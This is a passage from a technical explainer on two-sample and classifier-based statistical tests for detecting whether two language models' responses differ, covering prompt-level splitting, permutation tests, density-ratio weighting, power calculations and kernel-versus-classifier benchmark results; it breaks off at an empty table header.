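A test on 25 prompts can support two claims. The narrower one is that the models answer at least some of these 25 prompts differently. Shuffling the model labels within each prompt tests this directly. This claim may be enough for a customer whose product always sends the same few prompts.

The broader claim is that the models differ in a way that carries over to new prompts of the same kind. Testing this requires splitting by prompt, so that all the responses to a prompt are in either the training set or the held-out set. Suppose the discriminator learns that the new model, when asked for the capital of Australia, also mentions its population. That helps it classify other responses to the same question but may not help with any other question, so its accuracy on familiar prompts may overstate its accuracy on new ones. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues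 (2026) split by prompt for this reason in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*.

The broader claim also needs a different calculation of uncertainty. A new model might write longer responses to some prompts and shorter ones to others, with no difference on average. Within-prompt shuffling can correctly detect that the models differ, but this is not evidence that the new model generally writes more. To test for a general tendency, the analyst can compute the difference between the two models' average scores on each prompt and estimate the standard error from how much these differences vary across prompts. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, resamples whole groups of related responses for the same reason. The normal approximation is risky with few prompts. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) reports that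 the usual confidence intervals for grouped questions fail when data are scarce.

For the broader claim, adding prompts usually helps more than adding responses to each prompt. With the variances above, 100 responses spread over ten prompts give a model's average score a variance of 0.11, while 100 responses to 100 different prompts give 0.02. Whether a test succeeds can also depend on the choice of prompts. Gao and colleagues repeated their simulations with ten different sets of 25 Wikipedia prompts. Their test detected 8-bit quantization of Llama 3 8B an average of 79% of the time, but the standard error across the sets was 8 percentage points, which implies a standard deviation of about 25 points between sets.

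### When a prompt appears in both halves

The test is still valid when a prompt appears in both the training set and the held-out set, as long as both models answered every prompt equally often within each set. The prompt then gives the discriminator no information about which model wrote the response. The overlap only limits the conclusion to these prompts.

If each prompt went to only one model, having responses to the same prompt in both the training and held-out sets invalidates the test. The discriminator can memorise that the questions about photosynthesis all went to the new model and then correctly label every held-out response about photosynthesis. Its accuracy could approach 100% even if the models were identical. The analyst must keep all responses to a prompt together, both in the split and in the shuffle.

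In some data sets, both models answer the same prompt but one answers it more often. Suppose that in each half of the data, the old model wrote 15 responses to a prompt and the new model wrote five. A discriminator that recognises the prompt can label every response to it "old" and be right on 15 of the 20 held-out responses. A binomial test would count this as evidence of a difference, but within-prompt shuffling would not, because every shuffle keeps 15 "old" labels on that prompt and so gives the same number of correct labels.

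Even this shuffle requires a model to generate each response afresh. Some services cache responses, storing them and returning them again later. Gao and colleagues note that one provider, Fireworks AI, disclosed a form of caching in 2024. If a cached response appears in both halves, the discriminator can classify it correctly by matching the copies, even if both models originally drew their responses from the same distribution.

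### When the models received different prompts

A customer who suspects that an update changed a model may have only logs of past conversations. Suppose users mostly asked for code before the update and mostly asked for essays after it. A discriminator can separate the two logs by topic even if the model never changed. Hiding the prompts does not help, because the responses reveal the topic.

The best solution is to send the old prompts to the current model. The customer then has two responses to each prompt, one from before the update and one from after it, and can shuffle the before and after labels within each prompt.

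If the models can't be given the same prompts, the analyst needs a conditional two-sample test. Its null hypothesis is that the models have the same response distribution for each prompt, even if they received different mixes of prompts. In *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing*, Lee, Cha and Kim (2026) study the case where the conditioning variable is continuous, so that no two values are exactly alike. They prove that any test that keeps its false-alarm rate at or below α in every case has power of at most α against every alternative. A useful test therefore needs further assumptions.

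One model could, in principle, respond very differently to prompts that differ by a single comma, so any difference between the logs' responses might come from small differences between their prompts. *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (Kim, Neykov and colleagues, 2021) shows that this problem depends on how often exactly the same value appears more than once. Although text is discrete, users rarely type the same long prompt twice, so the problem remains.

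If similar prompts get similar responses, the analyst can group similar prompts and shuffle labels within each group. Kim and colleagues describe a trade-off in choosing the group size. Large groups can cause false alarms because they mix prompts that get different responses, while small groups leave little to shuffle. More data can make false alarms more likely unless the groups also become smaller, because the test becomes more sensitive to differences between prompts within a group. Chen, Hore and Barber (2026), in *Local permutation tests for conditional independence*, allow the analyst to form groups after seeing the prompts, but not the responses or the labels. They prove that even groups of two lose only a constant factor of power if the distributions change smoothly from prompt to prompt.

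### Weighting by the density ratio

Lee and colleagues also adapt the classifier test by weighting the second model's responses so that both logs have the same mix of prompts. The weight for a prompt x is the density ratio,

r(x) = frequency of x in the first log / frequency of x in the second log.

The weighted accuracy is half the share of the first model's responses that the discriminator classifies correctly, plus half the average of r(x) over the second model's responses, counting misclassified responses as zero. If the models respond alike to every prompt, the weighted accuracy is one half for any discriminator.

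Suppose the first log is 80% code and 20% essays, and the second is 40% code and 60% essays. A discriminator that labels all code "first" and all essays "second" has an ordinary accuracy of ½ × 0.8 + ½ × 0.6 = 0.70. The density ratio is 2 for code and 1/3 for essays, so the weighted accuracy is ½ × 0.8 + ½ × (1/3 × 0.6) = 0.50, which correctly shows no difference between the models.

In practice the analyst has to estimate the ratio, for example by training another classifier on the prompts alone. If that classifier is trained on equal numbers of prompts from each log and gives a prompt probability p of coming from the first log, the estimated ratio is p/(1 − p). Lee and colleagues train the discriminator on half the data, using the same kind of weights. They cross-fit on the other half, each time estimating the ratio on 80% of it and testing on the remaining 20%.

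The test assumes that both logs cover the same range of prompts. If only one model received requests for poems, no weighting can show how the other would have answered them. The ratio of prompt frequencies between the logs must not vary too much. If a prompt type is 100 times as common in the first log, each matching response in the second gets a weight of 100, and a few responses can then determine the result. The error in the estimated ratio must also be small compared with the test's random error.

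These assumptions matter a great deal in simulations. One of Lee and colleagues' experiments used ten numerical features in place of a prompt. At a sample size of 2,000, the weighted classifier test detected a shift in the average response 99% of the time when the ratio was bounded, but only 9% of the time when it was unbounded. Even with a bounded ratio, the false-alarm rate was 22% at a sample size of 200, falling to 6% at 2,000. On superconductor data with 81 features, classifier tests raised too many false alarms when a simple linear model estimated the ratio, and fewer when a more flexible model did. Numerical representations of text often have hundreds of features, so estimating the ratio for prompts may be even harder.

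Another way to test for a difference, without using the ratio, is to predict both the response score and the model label from the prompt, then check whether the two prediction errors are correlated. In the experiment with the unbounded ratio, this method detected the shift about 70% of the time at a sample size of 2,000, with a false-alarm rate of about 4%. But when the two groups differed mainly in how much their responses varied, it found a difference only about 4% of the time, no more often than if there had been none.

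## What theory says about power

The power of a classifier two-sample test depends on the discriminator's accuracy and on the number of held-out responses. Lopez-Paz and Oquab derive a formula that connects them for a test that counts correct answers. If the discriminator's true accuracy is ½ + ε and there are n held-out responses, half from each model, then

power ≈ Φ( (ε√n − z/2) / √(¼ − ε²) ).

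Here z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α (z = 1.645 for α = 0.05), and Φ(x) is the probability that such a variable falls below x.

The formula follows from two normal approximations. If the models are identical, the observed accuracy has mean ½ and standard deviation 1/(2√n), so the test rejects when the accuracy is above ½ + z/(2√n). If the models differ, the accuracy has mean ½ + ε and standard deviation √(¼ − ε²)/√n. Power is the probability that the accuracy in this second case exceeds the threshold, and the fraction inside Φ is the distance from the threshold to ½ + ε, measured in standard deviations.

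The term ε√n is the signal, and halving the margin ε reduces it as much as discarding three quarters of the held-out responses. Subtracting z/2 controls false alarms, and this term grows if the analyst chooses a stricter α. The denominator is the standard deviation of a single answer scored as 0 or 1, which stays close to ½ unless the discriminator is very accurate. In the earlier example, with 55% accuracy on 400 held-out responses, the fraction is (1 − 0.822)/0.497 = 0.36, which gives a power of 64%.

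### How many responses a test needs

Solving the formula for n gives the number of held-out responses needed for 80% power:

| True accuracy | Margin ε | Held-out responses, α = 0.05 | Held-out responses, α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.20 | 37 | 60 |
| 60% | 0.10 | 153 | 248 |
| 55% | 0.05 | 616 | 1,001 |
| 52% | 0.02 | 3,860 | 6,270 |
| 51% | 0.01 | 15,450 | 25,090 |

For small margins ε above 50% accuracy, a test at the 5% level needs n of about 1.55/ε², where n counts the test responses from both models together and excludes the training data. An analyst who expects 55% accuracy and holds out half the data needs about 616 responses from each model, 308 for training and 308 for testing.

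The margin is unknown in advance and changes with the training set. Suppose that training gives 60% accuracy half the time and fails completely the other half. The average margin is 0.05, but 616 held-out responses give only about 52% power, rather than the 80% they would give if the margin were always 0.05. This is because the test nearly always detects the difference after a successful run but detects it only by chance after a failed one. A more reliable training method would increase the power, but more held-out data would barely help.

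The formula can also greatly understate power when a fault is rare. Suppose 0.8% of a new model's responses are gibberish and the model is otherwise identical to the old one, which never produces gibberish. The most accurate discriminator labels gibberish "new" and everything else "old", for an accuracy of 50.4%. According to the formula, a binomial test needs about 97,000 held-out responses to detect the difference. But under the null hypothesis, this discriminator's accuracy varies far less than it would if each label were a coin toss, and a permutation test takes that into account. If there are five gibberish responses, all from the new model, the permutation p-value is about (½)⁵, or 0.03. With 840 held-out responses from each model, the chance of seeing at least five is 80%, so about 1,700 responses in total are enough for 80% power.

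### Accuracy compared with a direct test

Kim and colleagues calculate how much power an analyst loses by training a classifier instead of comparing the two samples directly. They study a case simple enough to solve exactly, in which each item is a list of d numbers and the two distributions are normal and differ only in their means.

The direct test is Hotelling's T², which dates from 1931. It measures the distance between the two sample means on a scale that adjusts for the variances and correlations. The classifier is linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which estimates the two means from the training set and assigns each new item to the nearer one on the same scale. Let Δ be the true distance between the means and N the total number of items, with equal numbers from each source. If the analyst knows the variances and correlations and holds out half the data, then for large samples

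power of the direct test ≈ Φ( NΔ²/√(32d) − z )

power of the accuracy test ≈ Φ( NΔ²/√(32πd) − z ).

N, d and Δ enter both expressions in the same way, so the accuracy test has the same rate as the direct test. For a fixed Δ, the amount of data has to grow only slightly faster than the square root of the number of features. Kim and colleagues also prove that no test can improve on the direct test's expression in the worst case. Accurate prediction typically needs more data, in proportion to d itself. In the theorem's setting, the differences are so small that even the best possible classifier's accuracy tends to 50% as the amount of data grows, yet the test still detects them more often than it raises false alarms.

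The two expressions differ only by a constant factor of 1/√π, or about 0.564, so the accuracy test needs √π, or about 1.77, times as much data for the same power. Rosenblatt, Benjamini and colleagues (2016) calculated in *Better-Than-Chance Classification for Signal Detection* that it needs at least 6.3 times as much, but they used a 2016 draft of this result, and the published version gives 1.77.

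The penalty comes from two steps. Splitting the data in half multiplies the amount of data needed by √2, or 1.41, and counting correct answers instead of averaging scores multiplies it by √(π/2), or 1.25. The test in *Global and Local Two-Sample Tests via Regression* (2018) avoids both steps and uses LDA's continuous output instead of its accuracy. The paper proves that, for a fixed number of features, this test has the same large-sample power against small differences as Hotelling's T².

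Kim and colleagues' constant applies only when the classifier is linear, the samples are large, and the distributions differ only in their means. The result holds for each sequence of distributions separately, not uniformly over a whole class of them. If the analyst doesn't know the variances and uses a classifier that ignores correlations, the constant is still 0.564 relative to the matching direct test. The accuracy test does relatively better when the distributions have heavier tails than the normal, and the constant rises towards 0.75 for the heaviest tails the theorem allows. This is probably because an extreme value can distort an average but counts as only one classification when accuracy is calculated.

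No comparable theorem covers a neural network that reads text, and text has no obvious direct test to compare it with. Hotelling's test loses most of its power when the number of features approaches the number of items, and is undefined beyond that point. Kim and colleagues recommend a tailored statistic when the analyst can specify the expected kind of difference in advance and a powerful test for it exists. They recommend a flexible classifier when the difference is hard to specify and the data are plentiful or highly structured.

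### What a score adds to a count

A count of correct answers gives the same credit for a score of 0.51 as for one of 0.99. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests*, point out that this greatly increases the statistic's variance, because near-guesses count as much as confident answers. The power of a score-based test, which compares the two models' average scores, depends on the score's signal-to-noise ratio. For a score h and equal numbers of responses from each model, this is

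SNR(h) = (average h for the second model − average h for the first) / √(2V₁ + 2V₂),

where V₁ and V₂ are the variances of the score for each model. In *A Witness Two-Sample Test*, Kübler and colleagues show that for large samples

power ≈ Φ( √n × SNR(h) − z ).

For 80% power at the 5% level, the test needs about 6.18/SNR² held-out responses.

Suppose one response in ten contains a telltale phrase that lets the discriminator name the right model 90% of the time, and that it is right only 52% of the time on the rest. It reports these probabilities accurately, so its scores are 0.9 or 0.1 for the telltale responses and 0.52 or 0.48 for the others. Its overall accuracy is 55.8%, and a test that counts correct answers needs about 460 held-out responses for 80% power. The signal-to-noise ratio of the scores is 0.265, so a score-based test needs only about 90. Counting is less efficient because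 it gives every answer equal weight, although nine tenths of the answers are little better than random guesses and add much more noise than signal.

If every response provided equally weak evidence about which model wrote it, using the classifier's scores instead of its predicted labels would not increase power, because the scores would take only two values and carry the same information as the labels. The benefit of using scores therefore depends on how much the strength of the evidence varies across responses.

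### Which score is best

Maximising the signal-to-noise ratio directly is awkward. It is a ratio of averages, so estimates from the small batches of data used to train neural networks are biased. Kübler and colleagues prove in *AutoML Two-Sample Test* that ordinary training achieves the same goal. Label the second model's responses 1 and the first model's 0, and define the squared loss as the average of (label − h)². With equal numbers from each model, their lemma states that after the best possible shift and rescaling of h,

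squared loss = ¼ / (1 + SNR(h)²).

Adding a constant to every score, or multiplying every score by a positive number, doesn't change the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR). The score with the lowest squared loss therefore has the highest ratio. A discriminator that always outputs one half has a loss of ¼ and a ratio of zero. In the example with the telltale phrase, the loss is 0.2336, so SNR² = 0.25/0.2336 − 1 = 0.070, which matches the ratio of 0.265.

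An analyst can also use the lemma for planning. Cross-validation within the training set estimates the loss on new responses, and the lemma converts that estimate into the number of held-out responses the test will need.

To find the best score, consider one response z, which the models give with probabilities P(z) and Q(z). Its contribution to the loss is proportional to

Q(z)(1 − h)² + P(z)h².

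Setting the derivative with respect to h to zero gives

h*(z) = Q(z) / (P(z) + Q(z)).

This is the posterior probability that the second model wrote z, given equal numbers from each. A discriminator trained to estimate that probability is therefore aiming at the score with the most power in large samples. (If the two distributions don't overlap at all, the loss can reach zero and the ratio has no upper limit.)

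Most classifiers train with cross-entropy instead, which is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct label. With equal numbers from each model, cross-entropy is also lowest at the posterior probability, so it works equally well if training can find the best function. If the discriminator can represent only certain functions, but can shift and rescale them, minimising squared loss still picks the one with the highest signal-to-noise ratio. The argument for cross-entropy doesn't cover this case.

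If the two samples differ in size, the responses need to be weighted under either loss. If one model supplied a quarter of the responses, those responses should carry three quarters of the total weight. The smaller sample's average score is noisier, so reducing the variance in that sample matters more.

### Classifier tests as kernel tests

Liu and colleagues show that both kinds of classifier test are almost special cases of the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), with a kernel built from the discriminator. For the score-based test, the kernel is

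k(x, y) = f(x)f(y),

so two responses are similar if the discriminator gives both a high score. Let a and b be the average scores of the two models' responses. Because independent responses have independent scores, the average similarity is a² within the first model, b² within the second and ab between them. The definition of the MMD then gives

MMD² = a² + b² − 2ab = (a − b)².

The MMD is therefore the absolute difference between the average scores, which is the score-based statistic without its sign.

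For accuracy, let s(z) be 1 if the discriminator assigns response z to the second model and 0 if it assigns it to the first, and use the kernel ¼s(x)s(y). By the same calculation, the MMD is half the absolute difference between the rates at which the discriminator assigns each model's responses to the second model. With equal numbers of responses from each model, this equals |accuracy − ½|, so a discriminator that is right 55% of the time has an MMD of 0.05.

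The MMD does not match accuracy exactly because it discards the sign of the difference from 50%, so it is as large for 45% accuracy as for 55%. Using it makes the test two-sided instead of one-sided, which needs about 27% more held-out data for 80% power at the 5% level.

### Learning a full discriminator or only a representation

A classifier test uses a kernel with only one feature, the classifier's score. Liu and colleagues argue that a richer kernel can use the data better. Their kernel applies a standard similarity function to features that a neural network computes from each item. They train the network to maximise the estimated MMD² divided by its standard deviation, a ratio that determines power in large samples. They prove that this procedure finds the best kernel in the family if there is a unique best one, the optimisation succeeds and there is enough data.

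They argue that held-out data can contribute more to a test with a learned kernel than to a classifier test. Training a classifier fixes the whole discriminator, including each feature's weight and direction, while training a kernel fixes only the representation. The MMD then uses the held-out responses to measure how the two models differ within that representation, by comparing each response's average similarity to one sample with its average similarity to the other. If training finds useful features but combines them badly, the held-out data can correct the combination. The test remains valid because the analyst repeats this calculation for every shuffle of the labels.

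In *A Witness Two-Sample Test*, Kübler and colleagues reply that the extra features have a cost. Features that contain little information about the difference mainly add noise to the statistic, and more noise makes a significant result harder to obtain. They recommend learning a single score on the training set, with regularisation and cross-validation to limit overfitting. They also prove that the ratio Liu and colleagues maximise equals 1/√2 times the signal-to-noise ratio of a single score derived from the kernel. It follows, as Kübler and colleagues show in *AutoML Two-Sample Test*, that no kernel can have a higher ratio than

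k*(x, y) = h*(x)h*(y),

where h* is the posterior probability. By Liu and colleagues' own criterion, then, the ideal kernel contains a single score.

This settles the question only for an analyst who knows h*. With limited training data, the choice depends on how close the learned score comes to h*. For example, a network might have ten uncorrelated features, only one of which differs between the models, and there might be enough held-out data for a test on that feature alone to have 80% power. A test that weights all ten features equally would then have only about 33% power, because the other nine add only noise. A single learned score whose correlation with the informative feature is 0.5 would have half the signal and about 34% power. In this example, the single score is therefore better than the ten-feature test only if that correlation is above roughly 0.5. Which situation is more common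 is an empirical question, and experiments by the two groups favour different methods.

### Dividing the data between training and testing

A larger training set usually gives a more accurate discriminator but leaves fewer responses for the test. In the power formula, the signal is ε√n, where the margin ε depends on the training data and n is the number of held-out responses. Suppose an analyst has 1,000 responses, and a discriminator trained on 500 of them has a margin of 0.05. Training on 800 would leave 200 for the test, so the margin would have to rise to about 0.079 to keep the same signal. Training on 200 would leave 800, so the margin could fall to about 0.04. Lopez-Paz and Oquab note that the best split also depends on the discriminator. Flexible discriminators can find complicated patterns that simple ones miss, but they need more training data.

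The usual default is to split the data in half. Kim and colleagues prove that this is optimal for LDA with equal samples when the variances and correlations are known, but they don't know whether it remains so when the analyst has to estimate them. In their setting, the signal is proportional to

√(training share × held-out share),

which is largest when both shares are one half. The loss from a moderately uneven split is small. Training on 80% of the data, or on only 20%, means that the test needs 25% more data in total. Kübler and colleagues also recommend an even split in *AutoML Two-Sample Test*, but say that it is generally not optimal, and suggest that future methods could choose the training share by estimating whether more training would be worth the smaller test set.

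Liu and colleagues reach a different answer for learned kernels. With N data points, they derive a lower bound on large-sample power and find that it is highest when the number used for training grows in proportion to

(N√log N)^¾.

The number of responses used for training should grow more slowly than the total, N, so the training share should shrink as the data grow. If half were the right share for 1,000 responses, the rule would give about 19% for 100,000.

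The two results differ because they describe different problems. Liu and colleagues keep the two distributions and the family of kernels fixed. Once the kernel is nearly optimal, more training data hardly improve it, but every extra held-out response still adds power. In Kim and colleagues' analysis, the number of features grows with the data and the difference between the distributions shrinks, so the classifier can always improve with more training data.

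Liu and colleagues' rule also assumes that training always finds the best kernel for the training data, which nobody can guarantee for a neural network. The rule gives only a rate of growth, without the constant in front, so an analyst with 1,000 responses can't work out from it how many to use for training.

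## Classifiers against kernel statistics on simulated data and images

Theory doesn't settle whether a discriminator's single score or a richer kernel detects more differences, because that depends on how much each can learn from limited data. Several groups have compared the two on simulated numbers, conference papers, physics measurements and images. None of these data are responses from language models, so the results are evidence about the methods but don't show how easily an analyst could tell two models apart.

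The experiments involve several kinds of kernel. The common Gaussian kernel gives two items a distance d apart the similarity

k = exp(−d²/(2σ²)),

where the bandwidth σ sets how close two items must be to count as similar. A fixed kernel takes σ from a rule, usually the median distance between items. A tuned kernel keeps the same formula, but the analyst chooses σ on a training set to maximise power. A deep kernel is fully learned and compares features from a trained neural network. An aggregated test combines many fixed kernels and needs no training set.

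### A small neural network against older tests

Lopez-Paz and Oquab used a very small neural network as their discriminator, with one hidden layer of 20 units. Its first task was to tell a normal distribution from Student's t-distribution, which has heavier tails and a sharper peak. They scaled both to the same mean and variance, so a test that compares averages cannot tell them apart. The Kuiper test, which compares cumulative distributions and works only on one-dimensional data, missed the fewest differences. The neural network and the mean embedding test did nearly as well. The mean embedding test measures how similar each sample is, on average, to a few reference points chosen on training data. The only maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) test in this comparison was a fast version that uses a small share of the possible pairs of items.

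The second task was to distinguish papers on one topic from papers on another, using 5,903 papers published at the machine learning conference NIPS between 1988 and 2015. The test sets contained 138 to 394 papers. The table gives the power over 500 trials at a significance level of 0.01.

| Topics | Neural classifier | MMD, all pairs | MMD, fast version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian inference and deep learning | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.26 |
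| Bayesian inference and learning theory | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| Bayesian inference and neuroscience | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Learning theory and deep learning | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Learning theory and neuroscience | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.54 |

The classifier outperformed the fast MMD by a large margin and the full, all-pairs MMD by a small one. Its lead did not come from extra false alarms. When both samples contained papers on Bayesian inference, about five false alarms were expected in 500 trials. The classifier produced one, and the full MMD produced 11.

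A third task, separating photographs of positive and negative facial expressions, was too easy to show which of the best tests was stronger. The full MMD had a power of 1.00 and the classifier 0.997.

### Deep kernels against a classifier with the same network

Liu and colleagues compared deep kernels with classifiers that used the same network design to extract features, so that a better network could not explain the result. They trained each test on one data set, applied it to 100 new ones, and repeated this ten times. In the table, "accuracy" means counting correct answers and "score" means comparing average scores. The significance level is 0.05.

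| Task and sample size | Accuracy | Score | Tuned Gaussian kernel | Deep kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higgs, 3,000 | 0.257 | 0.399 | 0.376 | 0.403 |
| Higgs, 5,000 | 0.592 | 0.447 | 0.659 | 0.699 |
| Digits, 200 | 0.193 | 0.234 | 0.188 | 0.555 |
| Digits, 400 | 0.646 | 0.706 | 0.363 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1 | 0.452 | 0.529 | 0.316 | 0.744 |

The Higgs task compares four momentum measurements from particle collisions that do or don't produce Higgs bosons. These measurements contain very little information about the difference, so every test needs thousands of items. The tuned Gaussian kernel does almost as well as the deep one. Over six sample sizes from 1,000 to 10,000, the tuned kernel's power averaged 0.564 and the deep kernel's 0.579, while the two classifier tests averaged about 0.50.

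The digits task compares real handwritten digits from MNIST with digits from a generative adversarial network. The tuned Gaussian kernel performs much worse on it, probably because it measures distance pixel by pixel. Moving a digit slightly to one side changes many pixels but hardly changes how it looks. A neural network can learn features that don't change when a digit moves this way. By 1,000 images, both classifiers and the deep kernel had a power of 1.00, so on this task the choice between them matters only for smaller samples.

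CIFAR-10 is a set of small color photographs that researchers have long used to evaluate image classifiers. CIFAR-10.1 is a later attempt to collect new test photographs the same way. Its creators had tried something close to an accuracy test and found no significant difference between the two sets. Liu and colleagues trained on 1,000 images from each set and tested on 1,031. Their deep kernel detected a difference in 74% of runs, and the accuracy test in only 45%. The mean embedding test, at 59%, also did better than either classifier. Every run used all 2,031 images in CIFAR-10.1, so these rates partly depend on that collection, and a new one might give a different ranking.

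The deep kernel's advantage over the score-based classifier was statistically significant on the digits, but not on the Higgs data.

### Separating the statistic from the training objective

A deep kernel test and a classifier test use different statistics on the held-out data and train the network for different goals. Liu and colleagues separated the effects of these two differences by combining several statistics with three training goals: cross-entropy, the MMD and the power ratio (the squared MMD divided by its standard deviation).

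They ran the combinations on the Higgs data, the digits and two simulated problems. One simulated problem, Blob, has nine clusters of points in a three-by-three grid. Every cluster is round in the first sample, and eight of the nine are stretched diagonally in the second. The other problem has two clusters in ten dimensions, and its samples differ only in how two coordinates vary together. The table gives the average power over the four tasks.

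| Statistic | Trained for cross-entropy | Trained for the MMD | Trained for the power ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.553 | – | – |
| Average score | 0.658 | 0.628 | 0.704 |
| Gaussian kernel on learned features | 0.581 | 0.529 | 0.727 |
| Full deep kernel | 0.597 | 0.646 | 0.761 |

The full deep kernel multiplies the similarity of the learned features by a Gaussian similarity of the original items. Accuracy is used only with cross-entropy training, because a count of correct answers changes in jumps and is hard to optimise directly.

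The ordinary accuracy test has an average power of 0.553, and the full deep kernel, trained for the power ratio, has 0.761. Comparing the same classifier's average scores, instead of counting its correct answers, closes half of that gap. This takes no extra work because the scores are already available.

The other half requires changing both the statistic and the training. A deep kernel with a network trained for cross-entropy has a power of 0.597, less than the average score's 0.658. Training for the power ratio instead raises the average score's power to 0.704, and the deep kernel adds further power only with this training.

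Much of the second half also comes from one task, the digits, where the score-based classifier has a power of 0.706 and the deep kernel has 0.996. Over the other three tasks, the classifier averages 0.642 and the deep kernel 0.682.

Training for the power ratio helped despite the proof that minimising cross-entropy leads to the most powerful score. That proof assumes that training finds the best possible function, which a network is unlikely to do with a few hundred images. The choice of score may also matter, because the proof concerns the predicted probability p, while Liu and colleagues average the logit, log(p/(1 − p)), which has no upper limit. A prediction of 0.999 has a logit about three times as large as a prediction of 0.9, although the probabilities are nearly the same. A few extreme logits from an overconfident network can therefore add a lot of noise, which might explain why counting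 correct answers did better than averaging scores on the Higgs data at a sample size of 5,000.

### Combining many fixed kernels

A single bandwidth chosen in advance can fail badly. In Blob, neighbouring clusters are one unit apart, and the points in each have a standard deviation of 0.17 in each direction. The median distance between two points is more than one unit. A Gaussian kernel with this median as its bandwidth treats all the points in a cluster as nearly identical and misses the change in the cluster's shape. *Learning Kernel Tests Without Data Splitting* (2020) says the problem is meant to have a difference on a smaller scale than most of the variation in the data.

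Schrab, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *MMD Aggregated Two-Sample Test*, avoid having to choose. Their test, MMDAgg, works in three steps:

1. List a finite set of kernels, for example with a range of bandwidths.
2. Compute the MMD for each kernel on all the data.
3. Declare a difference if any of these values exceeds its threshold.

MMDAgg sets the thresholds together to keep the whole procedure's false-alarm rate at or below α. *MMD-FUSE* (Biggs, Schrab and Gretton, 2023) instead puts the values on a common scale and combines them into a soft maximum, a kind of average that gives the most weight to the largest values.

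Both tests are limited to kernels that the analyst lists in advance, whereas training a network can adjust hundreds of thousands of parameters.

English, Fukumizu and Suzuki (2026), in *Two-Sample Testing via Generative Processes*, compared kernel and classifier tests on Blob. With 360 points in each sample, a Gaussian kernel with the median bandwidth detected the difference 5.5% of the time, about the false-alarm rate of a test at the 5% level. Tuning the bandwidth on half the data raised the power to 56%, the same as a random forest classifier trained on half the data. The aggregated tests, MMDAgg and MMD-FUSE, both reached about 93% without extra data. That was close to the 96% reached by a kernel whose bandwidth was tuned on extra data, which left the whole original sample for the test.

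### Thirty-three shifts on two image sets

Kübler and colleagues, in *AutoML Two-Sample Test*, compared a score-based classifier test with aggregated-kernel and deep-kernel tests on a larger benchmark. The benchmark starts with two samples from the same image collection, either MNIST or CIFAR-10, and alters the second. Some alterations add noise or rotate, move and zoom the images. Others remove many images in one class, or make tiny changes designed to fool an image classifier. An alteration affects 10%, 50% or 100% of the images. Each collection has 33 such shifts, and the researchers ran each one five times at each sample size.

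Their discriminator came from AutoGluon, which automatically trains, compares and combines many types of model. They gave it half the data and five minutes for training. The table shows average power over all the shifts.

| Test | 20 images | 50 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated score-based test | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| Automated classifier, using probabilities | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
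| Automated classifier, using only yes-or-no answers | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| MMDAgg | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| Deep kernel | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.65 |

MMDAgg has more power than the automated score-based test with up to 50 images in each sample, and the automated test has more from 100 images up. With ten images, MMDAgg has a power of 0.20 and the automated test 0.17, a difference that could easily be chance in 330 runs. It makes sense that fixed kernels do better in small samples, because the automated test uses half its data for training. With 20 images in each sample, it trains on only ten from each.

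The table also shows that the test loses power when it discards the discriminator's confidence. The second and third rows use the same automated method, but the third replaces each probability with a yes-or-no answer. The loss is greatest in small samples. With ten images, power falls from 0.19 to 0.03, because the remaining test set is tiny and the count of correct answers can take only a few values. With 10,000 images, there is almost no loss. On Blob, the same change lowered power from 0.54 to 0.37 with 180 points in each sample.

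Shifts that altered only some of the images were much harder to detect. With 100 images in each sample, the automated test detected 62% of the shifts that altered every image in the second sample, but only 24% of those that altered a tenth of the images. With 10,000 images in each sample, it detected all the full shifts and 68% of the partial ones.

When AutoGluon's time limit was raised from one minute to ten, power on the Higgs data fell from 0.33 to 0.25 with 3,000 items in each sample, but rose from 0.72 to 0.80 with 6,000. Kübler and colleagues think that with weak signals and small samples, a longer search overfits the data that AutoGluon uses to choose between models.

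### Raw pixels or pretrained features

An analyst can train the discriminator on raw pixels or on features from a network pretrained for another purpose. Kübler and colleagues tried both. Their pretrained features were the ten class probabilities from an image classifier trained to recognise the classes in the same collection.

These pretrained features helped most when data were scarce and the shift changed what the images showed. With 50 images in each sample, the test detected the removal of images from one class 57% of the time with pretrained features and 37% with raw pixels. With 100 images, it detected changes designed to fool a classifier 67% of the time with pretrained features and 37% with raw pixels.

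The same features made faint noise almost undetectable. With 10,000 images in each sample, the test detected the weakest noise 80% of the time from raw pixels but only 3% of the time from pretrained features. An image classifier has to recognise a digit despite a little noise, so the noise hardly changes its output, and more data can't recover a difference that the features leave out.

This trade-off shows up in the averages. The pretrained version leads by 0.05 at 20 and 50 images, but trails by 0.15 at 10,000.

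A test with good features may not need to learn anything else. An older method in the same benchmark takes the pretrained classifier's ten class probabilities and compares each one between the two samples with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard test for one-dimensional data, correcting for the fact that it runs ten tests. It needs no further training, so it can use all the images for testing. Its average power was 0.47 with 50 images, 0.70 with 1,000 and 0.79 with 10,000. A discriminator trained on the same ten probabilities had 0.42, 0.65 and 0.72. The automated test on raw pixels had higher power than the older method only at 10,000 images. But the pretrained classifier had already learned from 40,000 or 50,000 images of the same kind, and an analyst won't always have a classifier trained on such similar data.

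Lopez-Paz and Oquab wanted to rank image generators by how realistic their pictures looked. Tests on raw pixels could tell real from generated pictures almost perfectly for every generator, good or bad, because all the generators left faint checkerboard patterns. The researchers got a usable ranking by switching to features from a network trained on natural photographs. Whether an analyst should ignore patterns like these checkerboards depends on the purpose, since they are irrelevant to how realistic a picture looks but are evidence that two sources differ.

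### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

The October 2026 comparison by English and colleagues also includes handwritten digits. Each sample has 200 images, and the task has five versions, from easiest to hardest. Each result is an average over 1,000 runs.

| Test | 1 (easiest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (hardest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
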